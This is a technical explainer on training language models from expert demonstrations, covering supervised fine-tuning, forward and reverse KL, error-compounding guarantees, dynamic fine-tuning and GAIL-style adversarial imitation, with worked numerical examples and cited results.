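# Training language models from expert demonstrations: supervised fine-tuning, adversarial imitation and the methods between them

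## What it means to learn from demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, means training a system on examples of a task done well. An early example is ALVINN, a 1988 project that trained a neural network to drive a van by copying a human driver. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) cites it as a typical case, because good driving is easy to demonstrate but very hard to define as a score. The same is true of good writing.

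A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of one. Its first training, on a huge number of ordinary documents, makes it good at continuing text but not necessarily useful. Developers therefore train it further, and they can do this with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. The least demanding method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability of the expert's tokens. The most demanding, adversarial imitation, trains the language model against a second model, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the language model's answers from the expert's. Several other methods fall between these two.

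### Demonstrations, comparisons and verifiers

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is that question plus a good answer, which suggests acknowledging the delay politely, giving a reason and promising a new date. A preference comparison adds a worse answer ("Just say you were busy and didn't have time") and a human rater's judgment that the first is better.

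A verifier is a program or rule that checks answers. Mathematical answers can be checked this way, but nobody has a verifier for politeness. Zeng and colleagues describe a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in which the verifier gave 2 points for an answer that fully matched the known solution, subtracted 1.5 for a partial mismatch and subtracted 2 if it could not find an answer. Such a program can score millions of new attempts, while a demonstration provides no scores and no information about how bad the alternatives are.

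*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, says that imitation "can reach anything you can demonstrate" but nothing that people can only judge. It adds that a model trained to imitate can at best become as good as its demonstrator. That is a fair claim about plain copying, but it is less obvious for methods that infer the expert's goal from the demonstrations. Whether those methods can produce a model better than its demonstrator is an empirical question.

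It is also not settled whether demonstrations or comparisons cost more. Zeng and colleagues say that demonstrations are typically more expensive, and this must usually be true per item, since writing a good answer takes longer than ranking a few. For the InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for about 33,000. Another 31,000 prompts needed no human labels, because a model trained on the rankings scored the outputs. In *InverseRLignment*, however, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) argue that comparisons work best when raters keep judging the current model throughout training, which is expensive, and that the labels are noisy because both answers come from the same model. Both views can be right, and a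 lot depends on whether the expert answers already exist.

Expert demonstrations are often available when other feedback is not. Hospital records pair a patient's history with a diagnosis or a prescription, and support departments keep logs of what their best agents told customers. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) adds analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis, where nobody can write a program to check the answers because the criteria are hard to specify and acceptable answers vary widely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) points out that privacy rules may also forbid showing medical records to outside raters or to a commercial model. A hospital could still pay its own doctors to compare outputs, so "only demonstrations are available" usually means that other feedback would be too expensive.

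Sun and van der Schaar (2024) go further and say that demonstration data always have higher quality and less noise. That seems too strong, because a prescription in a medical record, for example, is what a doctor did on a particular day, and it may have been a mistake.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares SFT with training against a verifier on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Training with a verifier beat SFT by 15 to 19 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but by 3 to 4 points on MedReason, a medical reasoning set, where each score had a stated uncertainty of about 2 points. Some of the mathematics gap came from the SFT method rather than from the demonstrations. With Qwen2.5-7B, SFT reached 70.1%, training with a reward inferred from demonstrations alone reached 85.8%, and training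 with a verifier reached 89.0%. On MedReason, the inferred reward improved on SFT by less than two points for two of the models and did about two points worse for the third.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

Most of the theory here comes from reinforcement learning, the study of training by trial and score, and its terms can also describe text generation. The *state* is the text so far, the *action* is the next token, and the *transition* appends that token to the text. In Sun and van der Schaar's example, the first state is "The color of the sky". The model chooses "is", the state becomes "The color of the sky is", the model chooses "blue", and so on until it produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

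The *policy*, written π, is the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Multiplying along the way gives the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and then "blue" 0.8, the two-token continuation has probability 0.72. A *rollout* is one complete answer sampled from the policy, token by token. The *reward* is a number that measures how good the answer is. For text, it normally comes once, after the last token, and is zero before that. In learning from demonstrations, no reward is given, so training has to use the expert's answers instead.

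The transition is deterministic, which makes text an unusually easy case. A chosen token is always added to the text, whereas a robot that tries to turn left may slip. The transition stops being deterministic when a user or a software tool writes part of the text. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) use determinism to treat the whole process as a single decision: given a prompt, choose one complete answer from the enormous set of possible ones. The horizon, meaning the number of steps, is then 1 instead of several thousand. Both descriptions are correct, and papers switch between them. The token view is natural for SFT, and the whole-answer view is natural for a discriminator that judges finished answers.

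Determinism also makes rollouts easy to produce, since the model needs no external environment. *On-policy* training uses these rollouts, sampled from the model as it learns, while *offline* training uses only the fixed dataset. Cai and colleagues describe a mismatch that motivates on-policy training. In SFT the model always continues text that the expert began, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes.

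The word "online" has two meanings here. Sun calls the setting online because the model can generate its own rollouts, even though no expert is available to comment on them. Zhang and colleagues use the word only for learners that can ask the expert about the answers they have just produced. Adversarial imitation is on-policy but needs only a stored set of demonstrations, whereas on-policy distillation needs access to a teacher model during training because the teacher gives probabilities for the student's own answers.

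### Forward and reverse KL

Imitation means closing the gap between two probability distributions, the expert's p and the student's q. The standard measure of that gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), and it has two directions:

Forward KL: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

Reverse KL: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log [ q(y) / p(y) ]

The sums run over all possible answers, and the logarithms are natural. Both divergences are zero if the student matches the expert exactly and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights each answer by how often the expert gives it, while reverse KL weights it by how often the student does.

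Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and only B is bad. The expert gives B one time in fifty. The student model is too limited to copy the expert and can learn only one of two other distributions.

| | Expert | Uniform student | Peaked student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Answer B (bad) | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Answer C | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Forward KL from expert | 0 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
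| Reverse KL from expert | 0 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Training with forward KL produces the uniform student, and training with reverse KL produces the peaked one. This result comes mainly from one large term in each sum. For the peaked student, the forward KL includes 0.49 · log(0.49/0.05), about 1.12, which penalizes it for rarely giving an answer that the expert gives about half the time. For the uniform student, the reverse KL includes 0.33 · log(0.33/0.02), about 0.94, which penalizes it for giving B far more often than the expert would.

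Which student is better depends on what A and C are, so we can't tell from the formulas. If A and C are two wordings of the same advice, the peaked student is clearly better, since it gives a good answer 95% of the time and the other does so 67% of the time. If they are treatments that suit different patients, or styles that different readers want, the peaked student has a real drawback, because it almost never gives C.

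Forward KL is usually described as mode-covering (the student spreads out over everything the expert does) and reverse KL as mode-seeking (it settles on one peak). *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) qualifies the first claim with "typically" and the second with "often", and ties both behaviors to model families that are not expressive enough. These qualifications matter because, as Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, the two directions give nearly the same training steps and lead to the same result when the student can reproduce the teacher and starts close to it. The example above works only because the student could not reproduce the expert well.

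They also found exceptions to the rule that reverse KL is mode-seeking. In a toy model, reverse KL made the student less spread out than the teacher until the task became too hard, then more spread out. They did not see this reversal on average in experiments with real language models, so the rule of thumb probably holds for most practical purposes.

The two directions also need different data. Forward KL is the sum of a term that does not depend on the student and a term, −Σ p(y) · log q(y), that can be estimated from the expert's answers alone. Minimising it on a set of demonstrations is the same as SFT. Reverse KL requires the expert's probability, p(y), for answers the student wrote, which demonstrations do not contain. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) instead train a discriminator to estimate the ratio between the expert's and the student's probabilities. If the expert is a model, its probabilities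 may be directly readable.

### Five measures for comparing methods

*Stability* means that a method produces about the same result when the random seed changes or the settings change slightly, and that its quality does not collapse partway through training. SFT has a fixed target, while a discriminator keeps changing as the policy does. Cai and colleagues saw a typical failure in which their simplest discriminator's accuracy drifted toward chance as the policy got close to the expert, and its feedback became noise.

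*Expressiveness* applies to both the policy and the discriminator. A policy is expressive enough if it can represent the expert's behaviour, in which case the expert is called realizable. A discriminator's expressiveness determines which differences between answers it can detect. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that on many problems a rule for recognising good answers is simpler than a policy for producing them, so a modest discriminator may be enough. Cai and colleagues expect to need a discriminator at least as capable as the policy, since telling a good proof from a bad one also takes reasoning.

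A more expressive discriminator is not always better, because many of the differences it can detect are irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a much smaller student trained on its answers, using competition mathematics. Their scores differed by 5.5 percentage points, but their use of the word "wait" differed by 29. A discriminator that only counted that word could distinguish expert from student about 65% of the time, but a student that learned to match the expert's use of it would be no better at mathematics.

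*Coverage* is how much probability the source of the training answers gives to the answers the student needs to learn. Zhang and colleagues measure it by a coefficient, the largest value of π\*(y | x) / πᵉ(y | x), where π\* is the best policy the student can represent and πᵉ is the expert. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1. Suppose a small model can solve a problem only by long trial and error, and the expert writes such a solution one time in 200. If the best student always answers that way, the coefficient is at least 200. The student could use only about one of every 200 demonstrations of that problem. In on-policy training, the student writes the answers, so the starting model replaces the expert in the denominator.

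*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure, the share of the data source's answers to which the trained model gives at most 1/N of the source's probability. With N = 5 in the three-answer example, that share is 0 for the uniform student and 49% for the peaked one, which almost never gives C. KL can hide such losses because it is an average. In one of the paper's experiments, on finding paths in graphs, KL kept improving during training while coverage got worse. Coverage matters if the imitating model will be the starting point for reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives.

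*Sample efficiency* is the number of demonstrations a method needs to reach a given quality. Answers the model generates itself do not count, because no expert has to write them.

*Compute* covers the processing and memory that training takes. SFT processes all the tokens of a demonstration in parallel. On-policy methods first have to generate each answer one token at a time, often several answers per prompt, and adversarial methods then also have to run and update the discriminator. Memory depends on how many models have to be loaded at once, which is one reason Cai and colleagues use a single model as both policy and discriminator.

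## Supervised fine-tuning: copying the expert token by token

Supervised fine-tuning continues the exercise that a language model already knows from its first training, predicting the next token, but on an expert's answers instead of ordinary documents. For a prompt x and an expert answer y of T tokens, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the model's weights and the sum runs over the T tokens of the answer. Training lowers the average of this number over all demonstrations. It would be zero if the model gave every expert token a probability of 1.

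Minimising this loss means minimising the forward KL from expert to model, which for whole answers splits into a sum over tokens:

KL(p ‖ π) = Σₜ E [ KL( p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

The average E is over beginnings y₁ … yₜ₋₁ that the *expert* wrote, so a beginning that only the model would write has no weight. This is why SFT takes little compute, but it is also the source of the main objection to SFT.

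### One training step

Suppose the prompt is "The color of the sky" and the expert's answer is "is blue". The model processes the whole text in a single pass and computes a probability distribution for the next token at every position. The training program then looks up the probabilities of the expert's tokens. If "is" has probability 0.9 and "blue" has 0.8, the loss is 0.105 + 0.223, or about 0.33. The prompt's own tokens normally don't count toward the loss.

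The program then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights. The gradient is simple for the raw scores that the model computes for each token and then converts to probabilities. At the second position, the step pushes the score of "blue" up with a strength of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and pushes every other token's score down with a strength equal to its probability, so 0.15 for "grey" if its probability was 0.15. The program averages these pushes over a batch of perhaps 128 or 256 demonstrations, and an optimiser (usually AdamW, according to Zeng and colleagues) turns the average into a small change to the weights. The program then moves on to the next batch.

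This step takes little compute because the model generates no text and the program loads no second model. The target also stays fixed throughout training, and every demonstration gives a training signal even if the model could never have produced the answer itself. The drawback is that all tokens count equally, so a comma or an expert's mistake counts as much as the number that solves the problem.

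### Why errors might compound

SFT never trains the model on its own text, so a small mistake during generation can leave the model continuing text unlike any in the demonstrations. This makes further mistakes more likely.

Ross and Bagnell formalized this worry in 2010. If a policy chooses wrongly with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, its total loss over H steps can grow as H²ε, because there are H opportunities for a first mistake and each mistake can cause losses on up to H steps.

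With 500 steps, one point available per step and an error rate of 0.001, the quadratic bound allows a loss of 250 points. If each mistake lost only the point for its own step, the expected loss would be 0.5 points. The bound is somewhat loose. Even if the first mistake forfeits every point from then on, the expected loss is about 107 points, because the policy has a 61% chance of completing all 500 steps without a mistake. That is still about a fifth of the available points.

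The classical remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the policy acts and the expert then says what it should have done in each state it reached. The loss then grows as μHε, where μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If μ is 1, this gives the 0.5 above. If a single error is irrecoverable, μ can be as large as H and DAgger gives no improvement. DAgger also needs an expert to answer queries during training, which a stored set of demonstrations cannot do.

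Text is slightly different. When the only reward comes at the end, a model can lose at most the reward for one answer, so its expected loss depends on the chance that a mistake somewhere makes the answer wrong. In the example, that chance is at most 39%. It will often be lower, since many "wrong" tokens are harmless synonyms and a reasoning model can notice an error and correct it.

### The horizon-free guarantee

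Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the older analysis is too pessimistic about the log loss that SFT uses. The older analysis averages mistakes over steps, then multiplies by the horizon to cover the worst case. They instead compare whole answers and count an answer as wrong if it departs from the expert's at any step.

This way of counting removes the difference between training and use. If the expert always gives the same answer to a prompt, the student's text is identical to the expert's up to the first token where the student would choose differently. The chance of a departure is therefore the same whether measured on the expert's text or the student's, so moving from training to use does not amplify the error.

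Let Π be the set of policies that the student model can represent, |Π| the number of policies in it, and n the number of demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy with the lowest SFT loss satisfies

D² ≤ 2 · log(|Π| / δ) / n

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√p(y) − √π(y))², between the expert's and the student's distributions over whole answers. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. For a deterministic expert, the student's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most 4R · D², where R is the largest total reward an answer can earn. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 1.5% of R. This bound is the same for answers of 50 tokens and 5,000 tokens, because the horizon appears in neither formula.

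Ross and Bagnell are still correct that a policy with a fixed error rate per step gets worse as answers get longer. Foster and colleagues add that a fixed number of demonstrations does not imply a fixed error rate per step, because longer demonstrations also contain more tokens to learn from. They also prove that, under these conditions, no method that can query the expert can improve on SFT for every set of policies, although such methods can for particular sets.

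The conditions are demanding:

- The expert is realizable. A small student of a large model usually fails this condition.
- The set Π does not grow with the length of the answer. This is plausible for a transformer, which uses the same weights at every position. If each step had its own separate policy, log |Π| would grow with H and the horizon would return.
- The total reward has a fixed limit R. With a point per step, R equals H and the loss grows linearly.
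- The expert is deterministic. For an expert who varies, the error can shrink as 1/√n and not as 1/n, so cutting it to a tenth can take 100 times the demonstrations instead of ten times. Most language models used as experts do vary their answers.
- The demonstrations are clean samples of the behaviour to be copied. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, show that a noisy expert breaks the guarantee.
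- Prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in training.
- Training finds the policy in Π with the lowest loss.

Even where all of this holds, the formula shows how the error scales, not how large it is. If we count every possible setting of the weights, a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has a log |Π| of about 78 billion. No dataset is large enough to make that bound informative. Foster and colleagues also give versions for infinite sets of policies, with a less crude measure of complexity.

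Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the student's shortfall did not grow as they lengthened the task from 50 to 500 steps. But it did grow with length when a small transformer learned to close nested brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the strings get longer, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did rise with length.

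Zhang and colleagues tested the realizable case with language models. They trained each expert by applying reinforcement learning to the student's starting model, so the student could certainly represent the expert. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, SFT on the expert's answers matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. If errors had been compounding seriously, distillation should have had an advantage.

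### The gap left by imperfect training

Nobody can check the last condition for a neural network. Training stops at a good policy, at an unknown distance from the best one.

Foster and colleagues show that if training misses the lowest possible loss by ε_opt, the bound on lost reward grows by an amount proportional to R · ε_opt, again with no explicit dependence on the horizon. But ε_opt is the excess loss on a whole answer. An excess of 0.001 per token gives an ε_opt of 0.5 for an answer of 500 tokens and 5 for one of 5,000. At 5, the bound is too large to rule anything out. The bound therefore still grows with the horizon if the excess per token stays constant, and there is no obvious reason why longer answers alone would reduce that excess.

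In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found that the random noise from training on small batches barely affected the cloning loss but made the reward over long rollouts swing sharply from one update to the next, because the policy's own actions magnified tiny differences. Many standard remedies did not help, but keeping a running average of the weights worked well in both continuous control tasks and language generation. The smooth loss curve therefore makes SFT look more stable than it is, and sampled answers are a better basis than the loss for choosing when to stop training.

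### Does SFT memorize?

The guarantee covers only prompts like those in the demonstrations. The best-known evidence against SFT is about what happens on other prompts.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In a card game, the model has to combine four cards into an expression that equals 24. In a navigation task, it has to follow directions through real city streets. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B an initial round of SFT, then trained it further with either more SFT or RL with a verifier, using equal amounts of compute. They then tested it with different rules. Jacks, queens and kings, which had all counted as 10 in training, now counted as 11, 12 and 13, and compass directions became "left" and "right". In separate tests, they changed the color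 of the card suits or moved the navigation task to new cities.

| Test on unseen variants (%) | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text, new direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images, new direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, images, new suit color | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
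| Navigation, images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

SFT made the model worse in every row. The two methods differed in more than their losses, because the RL model could also try again after feedback from the verifier, and this contributed a lot. On the text card game, RL with one verification step improved results under the new rule by 0.48 points, and RL with ten steps improved them by 5.99. Chu and colleagues also found that RL depended on SFT, since every run that started from the base model failed because its rambling output gave the verifier nothing to score. However, RL could not fix a model that had already had too much SFT.

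Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the collapse from 80.8% to 1.3% in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They reproduced the effect with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model succeeded on 98% of ordinary puzzles and on none of those whose prompts renamed the commands. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, success rose to 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it was ignoring the instructions. These had been identical in every training example, so they had never helped it predict the expert's next token.

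The fix was to replace the command names with random words in each training example. Success with unseen names rose to between 84% and 92%, while success on ordinary puzzles fell to 91%. This did not help with harder puzzles, which needed demonstrations with written-out reasoning. With both changes, success was at least 97% on renamed commands and 40% on the hardest puzzles. The RL baseline reached 55% to 76% on renamed commands and 10% on the hardest puzzles.

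That baseline was not very strong. With a Llama model, it solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles it had trained on. Lin and colleagues have shown that SFT can pass on a general skill, but the reasoning in the demonstrations came from another model that the researchers had already trained on the same tasks with RL.

A newer rebuttal has the same limitation. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve tasks in other areas. RL raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse, and SFT on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, transferred less well than SFT on answers from the RL-trained model.

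Hou and colleagues then pointed out that RL had trained on eight attempts per problem and SFT on only one. They enlarged the SFT dataset from about 15,000 answers to 39,000, to match the number of correct attempts in the RL run, and this closed most of the gap. With 138,000 answers, which matched the total number of attempts and included about 98,000 wrong ones, SFT did about as well as RL. A mixture of 90% answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than RL. Their explanation is that a larger dataset includes more of the rare solution methods, which are useful in other subjects. They had a language model label the methods in each answer and found that models trained on more data used the rare methods more often in other subjects.

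Some of the original gap may have come from answer formatting rather than a failure to generalize. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained on single answers from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, and the RL-trained model scored 45.7%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the scoring program probably couldn't read many of the first model's answers.

So the log loss does not by itself make a model memorize, and a lot depends on the demonstrations. But both rebuttals relied on a large supply of reasoning from a model that RL had already improved, which most people do not have. A company with one human-written answer per prompt, all in the same template, is still closer to the situation that Chu and colleagues describe. It can at least easily vary the wording of its prompts.

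### SFT as a policy gradient, and dynamic fine-tuning

Other researchers put the blame on the loss. Their argument starts from the policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning, which samples an action a from the model and moves the weights in the direction

r(a) · ∇ log π(a)

where r(a) is the reward and ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. Actions with a high reward become more likely.

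SFT moves the weights along ∇ log π(a\*), where a\* is the expert's token. One can rewrite this as an average over tokens sampled from the model:

∇ log π(a\*) = Σₐ π(a) · [ 1(a = a\*) / π(a) ] · ∇ log π(a)

The indicator 1(a = a\*) is 1 for the expert's token and 0 for all others, so only the expert's term in the sum is nonzero, and π(a) cancels in that term. The right-hand side is a policy gradient whose reward is 1 for an exact match with the expert, multiplied by a weight of 1/π(a). An expert token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, while one with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 2.

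Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, see this weight as the reason why SFT generalizes poorly. In their view it produces excessive gradients on unlikely tokens and makes the model overfit them. Their fix, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token, which cancels the weight:

L_DFT = − Σₜ sg[ π(yₜ) ] · log π(yₜ)

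The notation leaves out the preceding text, and sg, for "stop gradient", tells the program to treat the probability as a fixed number. The change takes one line of code. Its effect is easiest to see in the upward push on the expert token's score:

| Model's probability for the expert's token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

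SFT works hardest on the tokens that surprise the model, and DFT almost ignores them.

The theory behind this is weaker than it looks. The weight of 100 would cause large swings if training sampled tokens from the model and relied on rare matches with the expert's, but SFT uses the expert's token every time, and the push on a score never exceeds 1. Wu and colleagues themselves call the reinforcement learning view a theoretical lens.

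DFT also changes what the model learns. The gradient of its loss is −∇π(yₜ), so it raises the probability of the expert's token, whereas SFT raises the log probability. Suppose the expert writes A 60% of the time and B 40%. A model trained with SFT settles at the same 60/40 split. With DFT, the average update always favours A, so the model ends up writing A every time. DFT therefore no longer minimises forward KL, and the guarantee of Foster and colleagues does not carry over.

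DFT still worked well in the published experiments. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged each model's results over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.1-8B were 1.0%, 6.3% and 11.0%. On olympiad problems, SFT reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. In a separate test, DFT on the model's own correct answers averaged 35.4%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO, a widely used RL method.

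The researchers sampled all answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. This favours any method that makes the model more certain of its most likely tokens, as DFT does. A lower temperature might have given SFT part of the same gain without further training.

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that tests factual knowledge, SFT improved accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT reduced it to 30.1%. The model assigns low probability to the tokens of a fact it doesn't know, and DFT gives such tokens little weight in training. DFT therefore suits demonstrations that draw out an ability the model mostly has, but is a poor choice for teaching something new.

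*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that DFT is closer than SFT to the objective of reinforcement learning in one technical sense, but also finds that DFT makes the model drift steadily away from its starting point, which destabilizes training. *PriFT* (2026) compares the two methods directly and measures more drift under DFT. DFT takes its weights from the model's own changing predictions, so likely tokens move toward certainty and unlikely ones stay suppressed. *PriFT* proposes taking the weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model instead.

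Anchored fine-tuning keeps DFT's weights and adds a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method on a model with 744 billion parameters, so it is practical at a large scale. Unlike ordinary SFT, it requires loading a second model during training. Lin and colleagues added a similar penalty to ordinary SFT and found that it helped with changed instructions, but less than varying the prompts did.

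Changing the loss also cannot make up for unsuitable demonstrations. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) describes small models that got worse at mathematics after training on answers that a reward model had rated highly, whether they were trained with SFT or DFT.

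## Adversarial imitation: training against a discriminator

Supervised fine-tuning gives no signal about answers that only the model would write. Adversarial imitation provides that signal by rewarding the language model for its own answers when the discriminator classifies them as the expert's.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, the standard form of the method, for simulated robots. Its discriminator comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), a technique for producing realistic images introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014).

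### From a divergence to a game

Inverse reinforcement learning normally has two stages. It infers a cost function under which the expert does better than any other policy, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy with a low cost. This is slow, because inferring the cost already requires repeated rounds of reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon proved that the two stages together solve a single problem:

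minimise over π:  ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

Here ρ_π and ρ_E are how often the policy and the expert take each action in each state, and H is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are. The function ψ\* measures the gap, or divergence, between the policy and the expert. The researcher determines which divergence is used by choosing ψ, a penalty on cost functions in the first stage.

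With no penalty, the policy has to match the recorded behaviour exactly. That is useless with a finite set of demonstrations, since the policy would have to avoid everything the expert happened not to do in them. Earlier methods allowed only costs built from a few hand-picked features. These methods trained well but could not capture complex behaviour. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

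For text, the state contains everything written so far, so matching states and actions is the same as matching the distribution over whole answers. Let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities that the expert and the policy give to an answer y, and let m be their average, (p + q)/2. Then

JS(p, q) = KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m)

This is 0 if the distributions are identical and log 4, about 1.39, if they do not overlap. (Many textbooks halve it.) Nobody can compute it directly, because p is unknown. But it also equals

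JS(p, q) = log 4 + max over D of { E_p[ log D(y) ] + E_q[ log(1 − D(y)) ] }

where D can be any function that gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. The expression in braces is the usual training objective for a classifier that has to label expert answers 1 and policy answers 0. Both averages need only samples. The demonstrations supply one set and the policy generates the other.

To see why the two formulas agree, consider a single answer. It contributes p · log D + q · log(1 − D) to the expression in braces. The derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

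D\*(y) = p(y) / ( p(y) + q(y) )

Since p + q = 2m, log D\* equals log(p/m) − log 2, and log(1 − D\*) equals log(q/m) − log 2. Averaging the first over p and the second over q, then adding the results, gives KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m) − log 4. The optimal discriminator's output, D\*, is the probability that the expert wrote an answer drawn from an equal mixture of expert and policy answers.

The policy should make the divergence small, while the discriminator has to find the maximum that defines it. Together they play the game

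min over π, max over D:  E_p[ log D ] + E_π[ log(1 − D) ] − λH(π)

where λ sets the size of a bonus for varied behaviour. Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that an action came from the policy, so D and 1 − D trade places in their formulas.

### The algorithm

Training alternates between the two models:

1. **Sample.** The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts.
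2. **Classify.** The program updates the discriminator on these answers, labelled 0, and on demonstrations, labelled 1.
3. **Reward.** The updated discriminator computes D for each of the policy's answers, and the program converts D into a reward. In GAIL, the reward is −log(1 − D).
4. **Update the policy.** A reinforcement learning step makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
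5. **Repeat.** The program discards the answers, and the new policy generates fresh ones.

If four answers to a prompt get rewards of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.25. Step 4 then raises the probability of the first answer with a weight of 0.35 and lowers the probabilities of the others with weights of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15. Ho and Ermon also limited how far the policy could move in one update, because estimates from a small batch are noisy.

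"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested GAIL on nine control tasks. On most of the harder ones, GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance with every dataset size. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target. All the networks started from random weights, whereas a pretrained language model starts with a great deal of relevant knowledge, so the size of GAIL's advantage probably does not carry over to text.

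### How the reward determines the divergence

Step 3 can use rewards other than GAIL's. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) derives the divergence that corresponds to each of several rewards by calculating the policy's average reward under the optimal discriminator.

One option is the log-odds, log[ D/(1 − D) ]. Since D\* = p/(p + q), the odds are p/q, and the average reward is

Σ q · log(p/q) = −KL(q ‖ p)

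Maximising this reward therefore minimises reverse KL, with the discriminator estimating the ratio that demonstrations alone do not contain. Another option is to use D itself, for which the average is

Σ q · p/(p + q) = ½ − ¼ · Σ (p − q)² / (p + q)

The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which lies between 0 and 2. The table gives the rewards for three possible answers.

| | p | q | D | Log-odds | −log(1 − D) |
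|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert gives it more often | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| The expert almost never gives it | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.01 |
| The policy almost never gives it | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The log-odds have no limit in either direction. If the expert's probability in the second row were one in a million, the log-odds would be −11.5, and a single such answer could dominate the update for a whole batch. With D as the reward, that answer would get 0.00001 instead of 0.01, which is almost no difference. So D gives steadier updates but hardly distinguishes a bad answer from a terrible one.

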